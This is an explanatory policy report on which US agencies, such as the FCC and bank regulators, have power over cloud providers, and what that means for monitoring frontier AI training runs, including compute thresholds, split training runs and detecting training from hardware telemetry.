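# Who Regulates Cloud Computing in the United States, and What That Means for Overseeing Frontier AI

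## How AI uses the cloud, and what powers a regulator would need

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power, storage and software over a network. A cloud provider runs the machines in data centers and charges customers for what they use. The usual American definition, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2011, describes "on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources". Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened the modern market in 2006, Google entered it in 2008 and Microsoft launched Azure in 2010 (Ramzanali 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*). Much frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depends on that market, because developers rent the machines they use to train their models and often the ones they use to serve them to the public.

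No federal agency has general authority over cloud computing, and Congress has never passed a general statute on cloud providers. (The CLOUD Act of 2018, despite its name, concerns government access to stored data, including data abroad.) Agencies that wanted to regulate these companies have therefore relied on laws on communications, banking, competition, government purchasing, national emergencies and exports. How useful these laws are for overseeing AI depends a good deal on who owns the chips, who rents them to whom, and what the owner can tell about the work that runs on them.

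### Cloud services and the sites where developers train

Cloud providers sell three broad kinds of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing power and decides what software runs on it. Platform as a service adds ready-made software, such as databases and programming tools, that the customer uses to build its own application. Software as a service is a finished program, such as email in a web browser. A company that trains a frontier model mostly needs IaaS, because it brings its own code and wants chips with a fast network between them.

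The distinction matters legally because a rule that names only one kind of service doesn't cover the others. Ramzanali notes that the boundary between infrastructure and platform services has long been blurry in practice. Access to a finished AI model is also hard to classify. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, class it as software, while Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, appears to count much the same business as a platform service when OpenAI and Anthropic sell it.

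AWS held 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%, according to Synergy figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Total revenue was $167.7 billion, up 55% from a year earlier, and AI-specific services made up about a third of it. Among smaller providers, ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. These shares measure revenue from customers, so they exclude chips that a developer runs for itself and understate how much AI computing happens outside the rental market.

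Frontier developers get their hardware under four arrangements, and often use more than one. The most familiar is renting from a large cloud company that owns the chips and the network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents from Amazon and Google, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. OpenAI did much of its early large-scale training on Microsoft's cloud.

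A specialist GPU cloud offers a narrower range of computing resources, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. CoreWeave, the largest of these firms, had revenue of more than $1.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that it had started from almost nothing two years before. In March 2025, OpenAI signed a contract with CoreWeave worth up to $11.9 billion. Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale are also growing quickly in this market.

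When a developer leases data center space, the landlord supplies the building, the power connection and sometimes the cooling, and the developer installs its own chips. In October 2025, Meta agreed to a version of this arrangement for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, leasing the site from a joint venture 80% owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Other developers own the whole site. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models in data centers it built for itself. SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, used to run its machines mainly for its own models, but in 2026 it also began selling cloud services, so it is now both a developer and a cloud provider.

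For a regulator, these arrangements differ in whether anyone outside the developer keeps a record. A cloud company has contracts and invoices for its customers. A landlord knows who its tenant is and how much electricity the tenant needs, though it may not know how many chips the tenant has installed. When a developer uses its own site, there is no outside party. Heim and colleagues therefore use the wider term "compute provider", which covers anyone who operates the hardware, including a developer with its own data center. They also warn that when the provider and developer are the same firm or close financial partners, both gain from fast progress and have an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it, so the warning also applies beyond in-house sites.

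### What a compute provider can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* remains the fullest account of what cloud providers know about their customers. It was written in 2024, when a federal order on AI reporting was still in force, and draws on privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. The paper mainly argues that providers should act as intermediaries for regulators, but its technical findings don't depend on that argument. The table summarizes those findings.

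| Information | Does the provider hold it? | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | A ceiling on the computation; the likely type of work | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster readings: power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Type and amount of work | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
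| Machine readings: how busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, more precisely | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents: code, training data, model settings | Normally not | What the customer is building, and from what | The provider has nothing to check |

The most reliable entries are therefore the routine ones, such as the number of chips billed. A customer can use a false name or a shell company, but it cannot easily get 30,000 chips while the provider bills it for 300. Size alone narrows the search, because very few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network. A provider could afford to check those few the way banks check high-risk clients, including by asking who ultimately owns the company. These know-your-customer checks would be much harder to justify for every small business that rents a web server.

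The provider normally cannot see the content of the work. Its contracts forbid it to inspect the customer's code or data except in limited cases, and customers would leave if it did. It may therefore be able to tell that a customer is training a large model without knowing whether the model writes advertisements or designs proteins. It relies on the customer to declare the model's purpose. Heim and colleagues saw a possible way around this in confidential computing, a set of chip features that let a customer prove one chosen fact about its work, such as that it ran a particular safety test, while keeping everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for this use in commercial operation.

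A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer did more easily than what it was for. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the hours rented gives the maximum the customer could have done. Measurements from the hardware, such as how busy the chips were, give a figure closer to the actual amount. The two figures can differ widely, so a law that sets a threshold has to specify which one counts.

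### A run of 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP, while FLOP/s is the number hardware performs per second.

Take a developer that rents 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak. The cluster, that is, the whole set of linked chips, then delivers

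30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Dividing 10^26 by this speed gives about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. A single provider could easily notice such a run, because one customer would occupy a very large cluster for over three months and the provider's own readings would show that the total had reached the threshold.

Now suppose the developer rents 15,000 chips from each of two providers and trains on both at once. Each half of the run performs 5 × 10^25 operations in the same 96 days. Each provider accurately records a large customer using half the reportable amount of computation. Somebody would have to add the two records together to see that the run is reportable, and no private party is in a position to do so.

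The developer could also use the providers in succession, running all 30,000 chips at one company for 48 days and then at the other for another 48. Each provider's total would again be 5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record speed as well as total operations, because a cluster that could reach the threshold within a normal training period deserves attention even if the customer leaves early.

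Whether providers must report depends on how the rule counts operations. If it counted capacity, assuming the chips ran at full speed for every hour of the rental, each of the two providers in the example would record 1.25 × 10^26 operations and would have to report. Splitting the work among three providers would lower the figure to about 8.3 × 10^25 each, below the reporting threshold. A capacity rule would therefore be harder to evade, but it would also cover customers who rented many chips and used them lightly or for something other than training.

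The literature calls this splitting compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reporting. Heim and colleagues thought that a well-placed threshold would deter it. They argued that a new generation of models tends to need about ten times the computation of the last, so a developer would have to spread a next-generation run over more than ten providers to keep each part below a threshold set just above existing models. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, that reasoning works for a run of 10^27, but a run just above 10^26 could be split between two providers, and the rise of specialist clouds since 2024 has given developers more providers to choose from. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that training methods which need little communication between sites make structuring significantly more feasible than before, though it leaves open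 how likely anyone is to try it. It also concludes that structuring will be difficult to detect unless providers share information. Sharing customer records among competitors raises antitrust and confidentiality problems. A public body that received all the reports would avoid some of those problems, provided it could also establish when two differently named customers were the same firm.

### Telling training from other work

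Adding up records helps only if the records describe the right kind of work. A cluster that answers users' questions (inference) may consume as much computation as one that trains a new model, and a threshold on training should not apply to it. Heim and colleagues reported that researchers had built classifiers that identified AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They cautioned that the tests used few types of hardware, that the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, and that a 5% error rate could be unacceptable if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

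Four papers from 2026 also test what happens when the customer tries to hide what it is running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Against the most difficult disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. It also marked about 3% of other work as training, so a provider that screened 1,000 innocent workloads would flag about 30 of them. That error rate is tolerable if a flag only leads the provider to question the customer, but not if it leads to a penalty. The largest machines tested had eight chips, so the method remains untested on a cluster of 30,000.

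The same paper distinguishes a cloud tenant, which controls its own programs but not the underlying system that takes the readings, from a developer on its own site, which controls everything. That developer could switch the readings off or feed false ones to an inspector unless the chips themselves prevented it, so software readings are much better evidence in a rented cloud than in a developer's own data center.

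Physical measurement offers a possible answer to this. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip with an external probe and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not in the classifier's training data. A regulator is unlikely to put a probe on every chip, however. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter for a whole facility could detect. Large training runs alternate between calculation, which takes much power, and communication between chips, which takes less, so the building's electricity use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise in the study hid most training over five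 minutes, but a full day of metering still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small trials, the disguise also roughly doubled the computation needed, or increased it further.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a mathematical model of a data center, and other machinery with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. Detecting training is easier than measuring how much is taking place. In a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden. Enforcing a rule with a numerical threshold would still require billing records, hardware readings or an inspector.

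Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs, and by adapting a finished model to new tasks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the line between training and inference may therefore stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. If so, even an agency with better sensors could enforce a training threshold perfectly and still miss part of what makes a system capable.

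### Five powers

Suppose a law required a report on every training run above 10^26 operations. An agency would need five powers to enforce it in the split case.

A regulator would need jurisdiction over the firm, which means the law must cover both the company and the activity for which the agency wants to hold it responsible. A statute on firms that sell computing to others would reach AWS as a seller but perhaps not Google when it trains its own model. A statute that covers American providers may not cover a foreign reseller of their services. An agency may well have jurisdiction over the cloud provider but not the AI developer, or the reverse.

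Rulemaking is the power to turn a statute's general terms into detailed, binding requirements. A regulator would have to decide whether the threshold counts capacity or measured use, when two rentals belong to one run, and how long a provider must keep its records. An agency usually publishes a nonbinding proposed rule, considers public comments, and then issues a final rule. Sometimes it issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments. Several attempts to regulate cloud companies never got beyond a proposal.

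Compelled reports give the agency facts that a firm would rather keep private, but only within the terms of the power. A right to survey an industry once may not allow the agency to require monthly reports, and a right to information about foreign customers does not cover domestic ones. For the split run, the agency needs reports from both providers, in the same units and with enough information about the customer's ownership to match them.

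Without inspection, the regulator would have to take those reports on trust. Inspection can mean examining invoices and machine logs, questioning engineers, or entering a data center to count chips and read a meter. It is most valuable where the developer owns the site, because no independent provider has records to compare with the developer's account. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections for this case.

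Finally, a regulator would need to be able to impose penalties, such as fines, orders to stop an activity, the loss of a license or, in serious cases, prosecution. Cloud providers can already stop a run in a rented data center by closing the customer's account, but whether an agency may order them to do so is a legal question. Fines also have to be in proportion to the money at stake, because a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run could treat a small fine as just another cost.

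### Where the powers come from

A statute binds every firm it covers until Congress changes it or a court sets it aside. An executive order is weaker. It can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers in new ways, but it cannot give them new statutory powers, and a later president can withdraw it. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for its demands on AI developers and cloud providers. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, about fifteen months after it was signed.

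Through procurement contracts, the government can require almost any security measure or audit as a condition of buying a service. This can be very effective with cloud providers, because the largest all sell to federal agencies, but the requirements apply only to what the contract covers, and they do not bind a developer without federal customers. Voluntary accords, such as the AI safety commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023, can start quickly and cover things that no statute mentions, but they do not themselves give an agency the right to inspect or fine a signatory.

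Relying on old statutes has also become riskier for agencies. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and required judges to interpret the statute themselves. An agency that extends a law on telephones or wartime production to cover AI computing can therefore no longer count on deference.

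Energy agencies have real powers over a data center's electricity supply but learn little about the AI it runs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while state utility commissions approve most retail rates and the terms on which utilities serve large customers. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, can require companies to answer surveys, although in 2024 it abandoned an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners after the industry sued, and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. Officials can learn how much power a data center requests and when it uses that power, but not who rents the chips or what the chips compute. They could not work this out from ordinary utility data, because billing meters commonly record use every 15 minutes or every hour, while the detector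 that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs at least two readings a second.

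## The Federal Communications Commission and the line between communications and computing

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has regulated the country's telephone and radio networks since 1934. It grants radio licenses, writes rules for telephone companies and fines those that break them. Every cloud service depends on a network to reach its customers, but the FCC has no general power over the computers that provide the service. The agency chose not to regulate computing in 1971, when a typical customer was a company renting time on a distant mainframe, and Congress wrote much the same boundary between communications and computing into law in 1996.

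### The Computer Inquiries

By the mid-1960s, General Electric and other firms were selling time on shared computers. Customers typed at terminals connected to the computers by telephone lines and paid for what they used. This was an early form of cloud computing, and it worried the FCC. Telephone companies had begun to use computers to switch calls, so the FCC could no longer tell from a company's equipment whether it was in the communications or computing business. A telephone monopoly that sold computing could also overcharge rival computer firms for lines, or make telephone subscribers pay for its computers.

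The FCC opened its first Computer Inquiry in 1966 and decided it in 1971. It declined to regulate data processing, which it considered a competitive business, and required the larger telephone companies to keep any data processing they sold in a separate subsidiary. It judged services that mixed communication with processing case by case, according to which element predominated, but this test became unworkable as computers spread through the network.

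In the second inquiry, decided in 1980, the agency drew a new line between basic and enhanced services. A basic service moved the customer's information without altering it. An enhanced service used a computer to act on the content, code or format of what the customer sent, give the customer different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. A telephone call was basic, while voice mail was enhanced. Under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934, only basic services carried the duties of a common carrier, a company that must serve everyone on reasonable terms. The third inquiry, in 1986, relaxed the rules on separate subsidiaries but kept the distinction.

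These decisions put duties on carriers but almost none on computer firms. A carrier with its own lines had to sell transmission to independent computing companies on the same terms as to its own computing business. The FCC also maintained that it had some jurisdiction over enhanced services, as a form of communication by wire, but had decided not to use it. At that stage, a later commission could in principle have reversed that decision.

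### Where the 1996 Act puts a cloud service

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 turned the policy into statutory definitions. Telecommunications means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this to the public provides a telecommunications service. An information service lets customers generate, acquire, store, transform, process, retrieve, use or publish information through telecommunications. The FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

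The FCC of 1980 never had to classify a GPU cluster, but its definitions are broad enough to show where one would have gone.

| Service | Under the 1980 decision | Under the 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A line to a data center that a carrier offers to any customer | Basic | Telecommunications service |
| Online file storage | Enhanced | Information service (storing) |
| Rented chips on which a developer trains a model | Enhanced | Information service (transforming, processing) |
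| A chatbot open to the public | Enhanced | Information service (generating) |
| A cloud company's private fiber between its own data centers | Neither, unless it sells the capacity | Neither, unless it sells the capacity to the public |

Infrastructure as a service is the least obvious entry, because the provider supplies only the machine and the customer decides what to process. But the statutory definition depends on the capability a company offers, and a company that rents out chips offers the capability to process information. The service also changes the customer's information, since a developer sends in text and code and gets back a trained model.

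### The Sixth Circuit's decision on broadband

For two decades the main dispute was over internet access, which lies between the telephone line and the cloud. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court deferred to that choice in 2005. The agency reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed that decision in 2017, and voted 3 to 2 in April 2024 to classify it as telecommunications again. The 2024 order restored net neutrality rules, which barred broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. Even this order, the FCC's most ambitious reading of its powers, excluded web hosting, data storage and content delivery networks from the service it reclassified.

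The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit set the order aside on January 2, 2025 (*In re MCP No. 185*). Following *Loper Bright*, the judges determined the best reading of the statute themselves. The FCC had argued that a broadband company only carries data, while the websites at the other end store and process it. The judges answered that a company provides an information service if it offers customers the capability to process information, even if it processes none itself, and that broadband lets customers retrieve information stored elsewhere. The FCC objected that by this logic a telephone call would also be an information service, since a caller can ask somebody a question. The court distinguished knowledge in a person's mind from information in a tangible form that computers can handle. It also held that mobile broadband is not one of the mobile services that the FCC may regulate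 as common carriage.

Cloud providers are in a much stronger position than the broadband companies that won this case, because they store and process data, while broadband companies mainly move it. The judges said everyone agreed with the FCC's classification of "edge providers", the companies that offer content and services over the internet, as information services. Twenty-three attorneys general later used that remark against the FCC in *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), by Arizona, California and others.

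The decision also makes it harder for a future commission to try again. Under *Chevron*, the FCC could change its classification whenever its majority changed. Another appeals court could still disagree with the Sixth Circuit, but it would have to find that telecommunications was the *best* description of renting computers. In August 2025, the groups that defended the 2024 order decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

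### A federal disclosure standard for AI models

Less than a year after that defeat, the White House gave the FCC a task that would require power over AI developers. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which mainly targets state AI laws. Section 6 instructs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The order doesn't specify what developers would report, to whom or how often. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that the order does not itself preempt any state laws.

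Chairman Brendan Carr accepted the task at once. The day after the signing, Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that the agency would start the proceeding. In January 2026, Carr said at the Consumer Electronics Show that state legislators had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026), he compared the requirements he had in mind with the light regulation of the early internet and said the FCC had 90 days to begin.

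The FCC's 90 days begin when the Commerce Department publishes its evaluation of state AI laws, which section 4 of the order required by March 11, 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in April that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the evaluation, so the FCC had not missed its own deadline. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state laws. It listed the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, but mentioned no FCC proceeding. An omission from a news article is weak evidence, but such a list would probably have included a formal FCC proceeding on AI disclosure, so the agency appears not to have opened one.

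If it does, the legal problem will be *Mozilla v. FCC*, a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2017 the FCC had classified broadband as an information service and tried to bar states from passing their own net neutrality laws. The judges upheld the classification but threw out the ban on state laws, because an agency that lacks authority to regulate an area "equally lacks the power to preempt state law" there. Carr's comparison with the early internet is therefore awkward for him, because the FCC achieved light regulation by disclaiming power over the service, and in *Mozilla* it lost the power to override the states as a result.

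Supporters of preemption can cite an opposing line of cases. In *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), the appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that Minnesota could not regulate Charter's internet telephone service, because state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. If that is right, AI models might be exempt from some state laws because they are information services. Justice Thomas has doubted that a policy of nonregulation counts as law that can displace a state's. The argument would also help with only half of what the executive order calls for, since a federal policy of leaving AI unregulated might defeat a state reporting duty but could hardly support a federal one.

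### The separate inquiry into wireline networks

The FCC had asked about state AI laws before Trump signed the order. In September 2025 it began an inquiry into state and local rules that hinder companies building wireline networks, such as slow permits and high fees for digging up streets. In one sentence of that inquiry, the FCC asked whether it should consider if "state or local laws seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibited wireline telecommunications services. Regulatory Oversight, a legal news site, quotes a similar passage from a parallel notice on wireless networks, in which the FCC invited commenters to supply "legal theories" for its authority to preempt. The FCC would probably have proposed its own theory if it were confident of that authority.

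Both inquiries rely on section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone monopolies to competition. The section forbids state and local requirements that prohibit any company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. The FCC may preempt a requirement that breaks this rule.

In November 2025, industry groups urged the FCC to use its authority under section 253. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for competitive network companies, asked it to look at state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit handling. INCOMPAS argued narrowly that the approach "does not regulate AI models writ large" and would help companies build networks, including facilities for AI workloads (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly pointed to AI that optimizes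 a network, finds and repairs faults, or answers customers. The argument is that if a carrier needs such software to run its network, a state that restricts the software also restricts the service.

The 23 attorneys general answered in December. Colorado's Philip Weiser led the group, which represented 22 states and the District of Columbia and included Republicans from Tennessee and Utah. They mainly argued that section 253 protects telecommunications services, while AI is software that provides information services. Citing *Mozilla*, they concluded that the FCC could not preempt state laws in an area it had no power to regulate. They added that Congress must speak very clearly before an agency can upset the usual balance between federal and state power, and that the 1996 Act does not mention a role in overseeing AI.

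They also argued that the FCC had shown no harm to networks. The Ninth Circuit has held that section 253 applies only when a state rule actually or effectively prohibits a service, not when it merely might. The attorneys general saw no connection between telephone networks and state laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software or automated decisions about consumers. They warned that because the FCC had not defined AI, its theory might even prevent a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief with invented citations. The states repeated the core of this objection in *Docket 25 276 Reply Comments* (2026), filed in the wireless docket. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and two allied organizations also told the FCC that Congress had given it no such jurisdiction.

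The attorneys general have the stronger argument on AI models and chatbots, but their claim that AI is always an information service goes too far. The statutory definition excludes any capability that a company uses to manage or operate a telecommunications system, such as software that routes telephone calls. If a state banned that software outright, and carriers could not provide service without it, INCOMPAS would have a respectable case under section 253. The attorneys general complained that supporters of preemption had identified no actual effect of this kind. Even if INCOMPAS won such a case, the ruling would remove one state restriction on carriers without giving the FCC authority over the model's developer.

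The Sixth Circuit's decision weakens section 253 further, because most new wireline networks mainly carry broadband, which the judges say is not a telecommunications service. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC to Vote on 'Top-to-Bottom' E-Rate Review, Local Permitting Shot Clocks* that Maryland has made this argument against Talkie Communications, a small internet provider, which replied that its equipment would carry both voice and broadband. If a broadband network must also carry telephone service to fall under section 253, the section is a poor basis for preempting state and local AI laws.

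In June 2026 the FCC turned the wireline inquiry into a proposed rule, which its announcement describes as a measure on permit reviews and fees (FCC, 2026). States and localities would have 120 days to act on an application. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026) notes that the agency asks whether section 253 permits such deadlines. Commissioner Anna Gomez supported asking for comments but doubted the rule's legal basis. She reads the statute as letting the FCC preempt particular state requirements case by case, and thinks it may not let the agency issue a general rule (*Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, 2026). The September 2025 inquiry had assumed that the FCC could declare a whole category of state laws invalid. If Gomez is right, the FCC would have to take on state AI laws one at a time, even if section 253 reached them.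 The last comments were due on November 5, according to the FCC's *Comment Due Dates Set for the Build America* (2026), and the rule remains a proposal.

### Whether the FCC can demand reports from an AI company

Preemption only removes state law. To require reports on training runs, the FCC would need a statute that gives it power over the company that trains the model or rents out the chips.

The FCC regulates telephone carriers with nearly all the powers an AI regulator would want. It can write detailed rules, require annual and special reports, inspect accounts and impose fines. Bode (2026) reported in Techdirt that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the FCC in a dispute over fines on AT&T and Verizon, which had sold customers' location data. Section 218 of the Communications Act also lets the FCC seek information from companies that control a carrier or share its owner,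 but only information necessary for the FCC's own duties. A carrier's AI subsidiary might have to explain how its software routes emergency calls, but it could reasonably refuse to say how many operations went into training an unrelated model.

Section 403 lets the FCC open an inquiry into any question that arises under the Act, and the agency can subpoena documents for an investigation. Neither power is limited to carriers, but both require a question about communications law. The FCC also has "ancillary" authority to make rules that help it carry out duties Congress has assigned it. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency could not use this authority to police how a broadband company treated internet traffic, because it had failed to tie the action to a specific statutory duty. A reporting rule for AI developers would face the same test, and its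 link to communications would be even weaker.

The FCC's existing work on AI mostly concerns calls and broadcasts. In February 2024 it ruled that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. It then fined a political consultant $6 million for calls that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, and the telephone company that put the calls on the network paid $1 million to settle. The agency had power over the caller and the carrier, and it took no such action against the developer of the voice software. A 2024 proposal to require disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements likewise placed the duty on FCC-licensed broadcasters. Carr, then in the minority, voted against it.

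Some AI and cloud companies do hold FCC licenses for other parts of their business. Google and Meta have licenses for undersea cables, and SpaceX has them for its Starlink satellites. The agency can require a company to provide facts that bear on whether it should keep its license. Servers also have to meet FCC limits on radio interference, so the agency regulates the hardware in every American data center, but only its radio emissions.

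The separation between communications and computing may be hardest to maintain in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centers. The satellites need a license because they communicate by radio, and the FCC can attach conditions to a license in the public interest. A commission that wanted reports on AI computing could try to require them as a license condition, although SpaceX would surely object that training runs have nothing to do with spectrum. Training the same model on the ground would not require an FCC license.

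The FCC therefore has no clear way to require a report from either cloud provider or the developer about the training run of 10^26 operations split between the two providers. It could ask a carrier about the capacity of a leased line between the two sites. The answer might suggest that the sites were working together, but it would not reveal how much computation they did. A large cloud company may also own the fiber itself, so there might be no carrier to ask.

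### Data centers of Chinese carriers

The FCC has pushed hardest against the boundary between communications and computing in national security cases. In 2019 it refused China Mobile permission to operate as a carrier in the United States, and in 2021 and 2022 it revoked the authorizations of China Telecom, China Unicom and two smaller companies. A company needs this authorization, under section 214 of the Communications Act, to sell telecommunications services, but not to run a data center or rent out servers, so the revocations didn't stop the companies from doing either.

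The 2024 broadband order would have closed some of the gap. Once broadband counted as telecommunications, section 214 applied to it, and the FCC ordered the Chinese carriers to stop providing it in the United States. The Sixth Circuit's decision removed both the net neutrality rules and the basis for that instruction. In March 2025 Carr announced an investigation into whether Chinese companies that the FCC had excluded were still doing business in the country through services they regarded as unregulated, and the agency demanded information from them.

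The FCC's legal authority here is strongest when it regulates American carriers, for example by restricting their connections with a Chinese company's network. A data center that no major network will connect to is of little use for selling cloud services. To order the company to close the data center or open its customer records, the FCC would have to show, as with any other cloud provider, that a communications statute covers the computing done there.

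## Bank regulators, who can examine a cloud provider

Three federal agencies already have the right to examine the work a cloud provider does for a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. These agencies only have to show that a bank has handed one of its own jobs to someone else, whereas the FCC has to show that computing is a form of communication.

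### How outsourcing brings a supplier under examination

The power comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. Banks were then starting to send their bookkeeping to outside computer centers, which an examiner limited to the bank's own offices could not have inspected. When a bank that one of the agencies regularly examines hires another company to perform a covered service, Section 1867 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets the agency regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The same applies to many of the bank's subsidiaries and affiliates. The bank must notify the agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

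The list of covered services still reflects the banking of the 1960s. The U.S. Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* (February 2023) mentions calculating interest, preparing checks and statements, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting or statistical work, along with data processing. A company that runs a bank's account software clearly fits. Infrastructure as a service fits less clearly, because the bank's own software does the bookkeeping. No court appears to have ruled on whether it is covered, but the Federal Reserve has examined Amazon.

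The agencies choose which suppliers to examine case by case, based mainly on how critical the service is, how many banks use it and how much risk it carries. Each examination ends in a report, and the supplier's client banks can see part of it. The agencies expect the banks to act on what they read, since banks remain responsible for work they outsource.

The agencies' power over the supplier itself is less clear. The Act applies the main bank enforcement law, with its fines and cease-and-desist orders, to a "bank service company", which means a company owned by banks, so this provision does not cover Amazon. The agencies could issue an order against an ordinary contractor under their general power to carry out the Act. Federal banking law also lets them pursue a contractor that knowingly or recklessly takes part in a serious violation at a bank. In practice, putting pressure on the bank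 is much easier. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, which kept its data on Amazon's cloud, the OCC fined the bank $80 million and took no public action against Amazon.

The agencies have put at least one duty directly on suppliers. Since May 2022, a company that provides covered services has had to notify its client banks, but not the government, when a computer-security incident seriously disrupts those services, or is likely to, for four hours or more.

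Most other financial regulators have no similar power. The National Credit Union Administration had a temporary power to examine credit unions' suppliers before the year 2000 computer changeover, but it expired in 2001. Regulators can sometimes rely on audit rights in a supplier's contract instead, but some told the U.S. Treasury that these may work less well than a statutory power.

### The Federal Reserve's visit to Amazon

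In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, calls this the first formal examination of a cloud service provider. Bank examinations are confidential, and nearly everything publicly known about this one comes from a Wall Street Journal report that August, which cited people familiar with the visit.

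The examiners looked at Amazon's resiliency and backup systems. According to Singh's (2019) Reuters summary of the Journal's story, Amazon let them read some documents on its laptops but not take anything away. The examiners later asked for more documents. Banking Dive reports that Amazon resisted and demanded to know how the Federal Reserve would store and use the data, who would see it and for how long.

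The timing was embarrassing because an intruder was then taking the personal data of 106 million Capital One customers and applicants from Amazon's servers, without the examiners' knowledge. American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon* points out that the examiners also regulated Capital One. But it is hard to blame the examination for missing the breach. The intruder exploited an error in Capital One's own settings, which a review of Amazon's backup systems was unlikely to reveal.

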